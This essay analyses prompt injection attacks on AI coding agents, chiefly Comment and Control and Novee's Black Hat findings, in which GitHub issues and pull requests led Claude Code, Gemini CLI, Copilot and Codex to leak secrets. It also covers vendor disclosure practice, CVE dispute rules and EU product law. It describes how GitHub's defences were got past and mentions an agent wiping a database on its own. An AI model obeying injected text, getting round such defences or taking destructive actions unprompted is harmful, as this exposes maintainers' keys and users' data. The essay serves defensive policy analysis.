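Inexperience doesn't fully explain why developers repeat each other's mistakes. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, the bank JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city had all fixed a flaw that let an attacker make their MCP servers send requests to addresses they shouldn't reach. This flaw is different from the one OX reported and has long existed in web software, so the protocol may not be the cause. But Google and JPMorgan employ many security engineers, and they too learned of the flaw from an outside researcher.

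## Comment and Control: agents triggered by strangers, with bounties but no advisories

OX's attackers mostly got in through settings pages that should not have accepted a stranger's command, but public code repositories are open to strangers on purpose. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either one can prompt GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, to start an AI agent, often on a machine that also holds the project's access keys.

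On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents. He named it Comment and Control, after "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers. He first found it in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, then tested it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. In his write-up, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), a stranger's text made all three agents post secrets on GitHub itself, so an attacker needed no server of his own.

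GitHub had the most defences. It hid secrets from the commands Copilot ran, scanned Copilot's work for anything that looked like a key, and blocked most outside addresses. Guan got past all three defences.

### Whose instruction it was

Anthropic's and Google's agents can start without any action by the project's maintainers at the time. A maintainer set up the workflow, perhaps months earlier, with a standing instruction such as "review every pull request". In the attack, the attacker makes the request that starts the agent, like the user in Hardy's story of the compiler. If "the user" means the attacker, "the user instructed it" is no defence, because the attacker had no right to the keys.

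The phrase makes more sense if it refers to the maintainer. In that case, the leak is a steered action that she may also have authorised through her configuration. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets by default from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project. A maintainer who overrides this protection so that an agent can review strangers' code has taken an avoidable risk. But this protection applies to pull requests, and the attack on Gemini came through an issue.

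The vendor also made some of the risky choices. Guan found that Anthropic's software started Claude without limiting its tools and gave it every secret the job held. A maintainer who installs a code reviewer expects it to read strangers' code, but she has no particular reason to expect it to run commands for them. Adversa AI pointed out that Claude Code skips its trust prompt in automated runs, so the prompt wouldn't alert her either.

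Maintainers can restrict who may start an agent, but the restriction can fail. In June 2026 GMO Flatt Security reported that one mode of Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub, did not check whether the account triggering it belonged to a human, although another mode did. An outsider could use this gap to start the agent with his own text. If a maintainer had relied on the product to keep outsiders from triggering the agent, it would be hard to say that she authorised this.

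Copilot is different because a developer has to assign the stranger's issue to it, so somebody does instruct the agent. But the attacker can hide part of the issue from human readers, and Copilot will still read it. As with the disguised links in GhostApproval, what the developer agrees to is different from what the agent receives.

### Three payments

Guan reported his finding to Anthropic in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and it could. In November the company raised the finding's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It also blocked the command he had used and added security advice to its documentation.

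Anthropic also stated that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit makes sense for a team that reviews only its own members' code, but it is awkward for a security review tool, because hostile code is among the things a maintainer would most want it to examine.

Google paid a $1,337 bounty. Guan told SecurityWeek that the company had added protective instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged, so a successful injection can do as much damage as before (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

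GitHub closed the Copilot report as "informative", calling it a known issue and saying it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to hide the secrets he had obtained. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It still described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and the money as a thank-you for a thoughtful submission. It said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

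Like Mindgard in its dispute with Google over Antigravity, Guan got his report reopened by pointing to a protection that had failed.

### Paying without a public warning

According to The Next Web, none of the three companies issued a CVE or published an advisory (a public notice about a flaw). A vendor that pays for a report but publishes nothing neither fully accepts nor rejects it as a vulnerability. It treats the report as useful to its engineers but not as something its customers need to act on.

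There is a case for not publishing advisories, since none of these products had a fully repaired version for a CVE to list. If Anthropic had said that the version that blocked Guan's command was safe, maintainers might have stopped worrying too soon. GitHub operates Copilot itself, so it can presumably change the product without asking customers to install an update.

But even without a patch, users can act on an advisory by changing a setting or replacing a key. Guan advises Copilot users to check whether issues they have assigned to it contained hidden text. He also warns that stolen secrets can appear in an automated job's log, which maintainers rarely read.

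People on older versions are the worst informed. Many projects sensibly tie a workflow to one exact version of an action, so that an unexpected update can't change what it does. But a version from before Anthropic's change doesn't even block the command, and The Next Web points out that scanners won't flag it.

Updating would help only a little, however. Guan told SecurityWeek that his attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle and would only need different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. Whichever version they use, maintainers mainly need to know that the agent shouldn't have strangers' text, powerful tools and secrets all at once. Anthropic's documentation now contains security advice, but someone who set up the workflow a year ago has little reason to read it again.

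The Next Web attributes the missing advisories partly to the lack of an agreed way to disclose flaws in agents. It also argues convincingly that this is no excuse, because a stolen access token does the same damage whether the thief used a prompt or an ordinary software bug.

### Whether to disclose every successful injection

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, thinks reporting successful prompt injections privately protects nobody. Researchers normally keep a flaw private so that the vendor can fix it before attackers learn of it. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on his blog mbgsec, Bargury argues that nobody can fix prompt injection, so the delay gains nothing. If a vendor blocks one prompt, another will work, often on the same day, and defenders relax when the vendor calls the problem fixed.

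He also argues that secrecy hides a choice from customers. Vendors decide how much safety to trade for power in every agent they build. In his view, customers can't judge that decision without seeing vivid examples of what can go wrong.

Bargury would treat successful prompts like malware. When security companies find new malware, they publish its hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets others recognise the file, as soon as they can. They don't report the malware privately to Microsoft or Apple as an operating system flaw.

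Anthropic's response to Guan supports the first part of this argument. The company blocked one command, but Guan says another would achieve the same thing, and he calls this kind of blocking "whack-a-mole". The comparison with malware is less convincing as a guide to what researchers should publish. A malware hash helps defenders without giving attackers a copy of the program, but a prompt's fingerprint would no longer match after a slight rewording. Publishing the prompt itself gives attackers something that may work immediately.

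The main reply to Bargury follows David C's advice to limit what an agent can do. If a vendor keeps secrets or tools out of an agent's reach, no prompt can make the agent reveal or use them. Guan suggests treating an agent like a new employee, who gets only the access the job requires. An intern who sorts issues doesn't need production keys, and an agent that summarises them doesn't need permission to change the code.

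Bargury largely accepts this. He writes that vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and that disclosure should concern "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt". By that standard, Guan was right to report privately that the agents had too much access, however he worded his prompts. A vendor can test its repair by checking whether a differently worded prompt would still succeed. Google's added instructions don't guarantee that it would fail, and Anthropic's block covers only one way of getting the secrets.

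Limiting access is harder than this suggests. GitHub had tried to hide its secrets from Copilot's commands, but other programs on the machine still held them. Removing an agent's access to the command line isn't always enough either. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, reported in June that an attacker could direct the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action to secrets on the machine. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

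The access an agent needs for its work can itself be dangerous. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows in which an issue in an organisation's public repository made the agent reveal data from its private repositories. A maintainer might want an agent to read both, but probably not while it is answering a stranger in public.

### Novee's follow-up at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference. These attacks also started from GitHub issues, and the attacker needed no rights in the repository. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a user's settings.

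Meged blamed the software around the models more than the models. In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark for a more dangerous purpose. For example, Claude Code's command checker approved a value as harmless text, and another program treated it as something to run.

Anthropic patched that route, and Meged found another, then a third after the next patch. The third leaked secrets through the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) covers that flaw and lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fixed version. The command-checker flaw has neither a CVE nor a published fixed version, according to 송's *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (2026).

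Google gave its finding the maximum severity score of 10.0. Its advisory covered a flaw that let an attacker run code before the sandbox started, and another in which Gemini CLI failed to enforce its list of permitted tools. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google also changed which projects Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though this broke existing setups. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* shows that the damage could extend well beyond one key, tracing a route from a public issue to editing rights over an entire Google Cloud project.

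In OpenAI's repository, Codex ran twice on the same copy of the project, and the first run could leave instructions that the second accepted as its own. According to Novee, OpenAI was the vendor that said the behaviour was as designed, replying that Codex's sandbox had worked exactly as documented. The "as designed" in the headline of 송's article is Anthropic's answer to a different finding, about projects the user already trusts.

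OpenAI's statement about the sandbox may well be true, but it doesn't address the file sharing between two runs that caused this problem. OpenAI evidently saw a problem too, because it separated the runs and told users to treat instruction files in a project as untrusted. These changes protect its own repository and anyone who reads the new guidance. Witts writes that the vendors patched everything, but customers who had copied the old setup had no new version of Codex to install.

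| Finding | Vendor's change | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Blocked one command; added security advice | None |
| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Added instructions to the prompt | None |
| Guan: GitHub Copilot agent | Said it was exploring further restrictions | None |
| Novee: Claude Code's command checker | Removed command-line access from the workflow | None |
| Novee: leak through download counts | Fixed in Claude Code 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 |
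| Novee: Gemini CLI | Fixed in version 0.39.1; stricter trust when unattended | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Novee: Codex | Separated the runs in its own repository; new guidance | None |

### Why August ended differently

Severity doesn't explain which findings received a CVE. Anthropic scored Guan's finding 9.4 but issued no CVE, then issued one for the leak through download counts, which it scored 6.0. The US National Vulnerability Database gave that leak 9.1, though it used a different version of the scoring system. Meged's command-checker attack has no CVE, even though it let him run code, which is usually worse than leaking data.

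The type of repair explains more. The two findings with CVEs concerned specific faults in products with version numbers, and users could install a version without those faults. Anthropic could also have named a version that included its response to Guan, but that version would have blocked only one command. OpenAI had changed a workflow and some documentation, so it had no repaired version of Codex to announce. GitHub's case fits this explanation less well, because Guan had shown that a specific filter failed. But GitHub had not finished restricting access when it paid him.

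Meged's choice of targets probably mattered too. After Guan's reports, a vendor could still say that maintainers should configure their workflows more carefully. Meged's targets were repositories where the vendor had configured the workflow itself and its own keys were at risk, so it could not give that answer. An attacker who took over one of these repositories might also have reached everyone who installs the vendor's software.

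The CVE for Claude Code led to warnings that users of the April products didn't get. GitLab reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which tells people who update manually to install the latest version. GitLab also offers a scanner that detects the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists a Red Hat product that contains an affected version of Claude Code. Red Hat has deferred the fix, so its customers remain exposed, but they can find out that they are and decide what to do.

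A CVE for a product can fail to reach people who copied a risky workflow. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. In November, Worty and Madder's *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) described another attack that began with an issue in OpenAI's Codex repository. That attack involved escaping the sandbox, so OpenAI would find it harder to answer that the sandbox had worked as documented.

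## Who can overrule a vendor: CVE numbering and European product law

Nobody can make a vendor pay a bounty, but the vendor doesn't always make the final decision on whether a flaw receives a CVE. In the European Union, regulators and courts will also judge software by standards that its maker didn't write.

### How the CVE Program defines a vulnerability

The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE Program, and its sole sponsor is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit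 security policy". A vendor's threat model is an explicit policy. The word "implicit" lets a researcher argue that a policy also exists where a product leads people to expect something, for example that an approval prompt will show which file the agent is about to change.

Several disputes concern default settings, for which the rules are more specific. A default should count as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if attackers can exploit it directly. It need not count if it is widely known and consistently well documented. Changes that an authorised user makes to the settings, or while the program is running, should not count if they are well documented or commonly understood.

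That last rule helps Anthropic against LayerX if the user had switched off the prompts herself. A vendor might also cite it whenever a user approved an action, since the user clicks while the program is running. But an edit to a different file from the one shown in the approval prompt is neither well documented nor commonly understood.

Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. Vendors could reasonably put a model's training against prompt injection in this category, and perhaps classifiers such as the one in Anthropic's Auto Mode. The exception is a specific flaw in how the vendor built the protection, which would include a bug that gives the classifier the wrong file name.

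Under the rules, a flaw should also get a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, and the public should be told about it if people outside the company need to act. This weakens one argument for the silence after Comment and Control, that there was no repaired version to announce. The rules favour Anthropic on MCP, because flawed applications get separate CVEs if the component they share can be used securely.

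### When the vendor assigns the numbers

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. There were nearly 500 of them in January 2026, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Anthropic became one on 28 July, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). By then it had refused the reports from LayerX, Adversa and Wiz. Anyone who wants a CVE for a flaw in Claude Code must now give Anthropic the first chance to assign it.

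A vendor's yes carries more weight than its no. If it says that a vulnerability exists, the other authorities should agree, but the CVE Program has no matching rule for a denial. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root, an organisation that supervises numbering authorities, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must have another authority number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
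| The flaw is not public, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability | The person asking for the number must use the dispute process |
| The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts it but won't number it | Another authority with a suitable scope may do so, or may ask an authority of last resort, such as MITRE |

These rules give researchers an awkward incentive to publish a flaw, because publishing gets them a review with a deadline. A researcher who keeps the flaw private for the vendor's sake has to go through the dispute process.

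In its first dispute policy, the CVE Program (2022) gave a numbering authority three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally five more to decide it. The researcher could then appeal to the Root, then to a top-level Root such as MITRE, and finally to a Council of Roots, which could decline the case. Red Hat, a Root, lists refusing to assign a CVE number to a vulnerability among the possible breaches that people can complain about.

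Appeals can take much longer than those deadlines suggest. curl, a widely used data transfer program, is its own numbering authority. Its developers fixed a bug in how curl checked a website's identity, but refused a CVE because an attack would need a series of very unlikely conditions. According to daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute*, MITRE passed them the dispute on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for their reasons again in May and June, and they gave much the same answer each time. On 24 June, MITRE upheld the refusal as final in a short message that adopted curl's reasoning.

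The post also gives a good reason for refusing some CVE numbers. curl has around thirty billion installations, so each CVE creates work for security teams worldwide. That work is hard to justify for a nearly impossible attack, but easier to justify when users can protect themselves by changing a setting, as they could in several of the disputes about agents.

Other appeals succeed, as in a case described in undated minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme. One numbering authority took up a researcher's report against a vendor that was also a numbering authority, and eventually published the CVE itself. A researcher backed by another authority probably has a better chance than one who appeals alone.

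### What the "disputed" tag means

A CVE can also exist while the vendor denies that there is a flaw. The programme's 2022 policy gives the example of a vendor who responds to a researcher's vulnerability report by saying the product is behaving as intended. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the entry can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag, and the current rules require an explanation beside it. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* distinguishes this tag from rejection, which withdraws the entry, and notes that a dispute can last indefinitely.

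Disputed entries are rare. runZero counted 40,480 entries numbered for 2025, of which 120 were tagged as disputed in early January 2026. The programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute. For 2024, 105 were tagged and 82 rejected, so vendors sometimes get an entry withdrawn. These counts are little help in estimating how often vendors refuse to assign a number, because the catalogue omits flaws that never get one.

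Some maintainers dislike the "disputed" tag. One of them, in an earlier post on daniel.haxx.se, objected to an entry he considered plainly wrong, and compared the label to calling it a "disputed" fact that the earth is flat. His objection is weaker in disputes about agents. Wiz and Anthropic, for example, disagreed mainly about whether the user's approval counted. A disputed entry would have shown customers both positions and let them decide what to do. The CVE Board (2025) discussed whether a panel should settle long-running disputes, but for this reason some participants preferred to keep presenting both sides.

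### Guidance on flaws in AI products

Numbering authorities may not refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI. When they can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, they should assign a CVE so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem.

In October 2025, the programme's AI working group presented a draft playbook with more detailed guidance to the CVE Board. It covered prompt injection among other problems, and the group stressed that most issues arise in applications, not in the models they use. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, likewise argues that CVEs should generally describe flaws in applications and frameworks. It thinks application designers should deal with a model's statistical behaviour, such as its susceptibility to hostile input. This position relieves model makers of responsibility for that behaviour, but it puts pressure on companies that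 sell an agent together with the model, since they also design the application.

The flaws are still hard to classify. According to an entry on prompts in the CWE, the standard list of software weaknesses, indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and belong under another heading.

Defenders shouldn't treat a missing CVE as proof that a product is safe. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA issued a directive in August 2026 telling US government agencies that the CVE Program does not list every vulnerability and that they should also fix the unlisted ones.

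### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a network or another device. A commercial coding agent fits that description. The Act also covers remote processing if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to work. This probably includes a model running on the vendor's servers. The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

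Article 3 defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The Act takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier regulation, where it means any circumstance, event or action that could damage computer systems or harm their users. Read literally, this definition doesn't require malice, so an agent's own mistake might count as a cyber threat. But an "exploitable" vulnerability is one that an adversary could use in practice, which suggests that the lawmakers mainly had attackers in mind. No court has decided whether the definition of a vulnerability covers an agent that wipes a database on its own initiative, as at PocketOS.

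Manufacturers must assess the risks of a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and both limit what a threat model can exclude. The intended purpose includes what the manufacturer says in its advertising, so a regulator could hold Anthropic to its launch post for Desktop Extensions. Foreseeable use includes what people are likely to do even if the manufacturer advises against it. Anthropic found that users approve about 93% of prompts, so it would be hard for the company to argue that an inattentive click was unforeseeable.

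Annex I lists the security requirements. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration, where the risk assessment makes these requirements relevant. The default configuration may differ only if the product is tailor-made and its manufacturer and business customer have agreed otherwise. The product must also protect data, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw it fixes, though it may delay this in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. Fixing flaws without disclosing them will therefore become hard to defend in the EU. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

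The duty to report attacks starts earlier, on 11 September 2026 under the text adopted in 2024, and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning to the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national response team. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. It must also inform affected users.

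A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Good-faith research doesn't count, so demonstrations such as TrustFall and GhostApproval would not trigger the duty. If criminals used the same technique, a vendor couldn't avoid the duty just because its threat model excludes that technique, since the legal definition doesn't refer to threat models. The vendor might still argue that the user gave permission, which would reopen the dispute about consent.

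National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product, and fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Product Liability Directive

Someone who has lost her files gets no money from those fines. She may get compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and courts will have to work out how that rule applies to an agent that a customer installed earlier and has updated since.

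The directive explicitly treats software as a product but again excludes non-commercial open-source software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements.

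The directive's recitals guide courts but don't bind them. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor that relies on an approval prompt to make a dangerous default acceptable would have to overcome both points.

Destroyed or corrupted data counts as damage only if the owner didn't use it for professional purposes. According to the recitals, even partly professional use rules out compensation, and there may be no loss if the owner can restore the data for free. Leaked data is a matter for privacy law. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like PocketOS could not use the directive to recover the cost of a lost database, and a developer whose work keys leaked could not recover anything under it either. They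 would depend mainly on contracts and other national law.

An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. Her own fault can reduce or eliminate that amount, for example if she negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

### A misleading prompt under both laws

Suppose that in 2028 a woman in France uses a newly released commercial agent at home to build a website about her family history. She downloads a stranger's template, which contains a disguised link. The agent asks to update a settings file, she approves, and it overwrites the only copy of her family tree. The vendor says she trusted the folder and approved the edit.

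Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the argument would probably centre on whether she had authorised the change. On the most natural reading, she had authorised a change to the settings file only, so the product failed to protect her data. The vendor could reply that she accepted everything in the folder, including the link, when she chose to trust it. The Act doesn't define authorisation by the user. The vendor could also present its threat model as part of its risk assessment, and argue that better prompts would be pointless when the author of a trusted project has easier ways to attack. A regulator could accept this as engineering evidence, but would still have to decide whether people foreseeably open strangers' templates, which they plainly do.

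Her claim for compensation looks fairly strong, because the family tree is private data and she had no backup. If she shows that the vendor broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. The vendor would find it hard to call her careless, since the prompt did not show the destination. If the prompt had named the family tree and she had clicked without looking, the vendor could argue that she was partly at fault. She might answer that the vendor should have foreseen such inattention.

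Vendors might also try the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. That defence would do little for them here, because links that misdirect programs have been a known problem for decades. It is also hard to reconcile with the common reply that prompt injection is a known limitation of all language models, since the defence covers defects that were impossible to discover, not known ones that are impossible to fix.

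She could make much the same claim if the agent had overwritten the family tree through its own bad judgement, with no attacker involved. The directive's test is whether the product was unsafe, so it covers inferred actions more clearly than the CVE rules or most bug bounties do.

| Question | Can the vendor's threat model answer it? | Who decides in the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the researcher get a bounty? | Yes | The vendor |
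| Does the flaw get a CVE? | At first, if the vendor is a numbering authority | A Root, MITRE or the Council of Roots |
| Which risks did the vendor consider? | Yes, as evidence | The regulator reviews it |
| Was her use of the agent foreseeable? | No | The regulator or a court |
| Did she authorise the change to the family tree? | No | The regulator or a court; no court has decided this |
| Was the prompt a defect? | No | A court; none has decided this under the new directive |
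| Was she partly at fault? | No | A court; none has decided this under the new directive |

### What an incident report would have to record

To win, she would need evidence of what the prompt displayed and what the agent then did. A vulnerability report is little help because it describes a weakness that could affect any user of the product, whereas an incident report describes a particular harmful event. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what an incident report should contain when someone attacks an agent. They found no existing standard for these reports.

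An agent's failure can build up over many steps, whereas an ordinary AI system may go wrong in a single answer. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to include the messages, the model's written reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools it used and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task. They also distinguish the autonomy the design allowed from the autonomy the agent had at the time, which can range from needing the user's approval for each change to running continuously.

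The EU's AI Act already requires some logging and incident reporting, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out several gaps. Companies need to keep the required logs for only six months, which may be too short to notice a slowly prepared attack. The Act doesn't specify how to record tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a general coding agent probably isn't high-risk. The reporting duty also applies only to certain kinds of harm, so an attacker could take control of an agent without anyone having to report it.

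Some of the gaps are harder to close by law. Components that each work as designed may still do damage in combination, as in LayerX's attack. Attackers may tamper with the logs, and detailed logs can expose private data. Pustozerova and colleagues write that when an agent faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user, the threat model determines whether this is a security incident. A vendor could then use the same argument it uses to refuse a CVE to keep the event out of the security statistics.

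Their list of things to record has no separate entry for what an approval prompt displayed. It includes messages between the agent and the user, but a prompt usually comes from the software around the model, so it might not count as one of those messages. In the French case, the log could then show that she clicked yes and that the family tree changed, but not that the prompt had named a different file.
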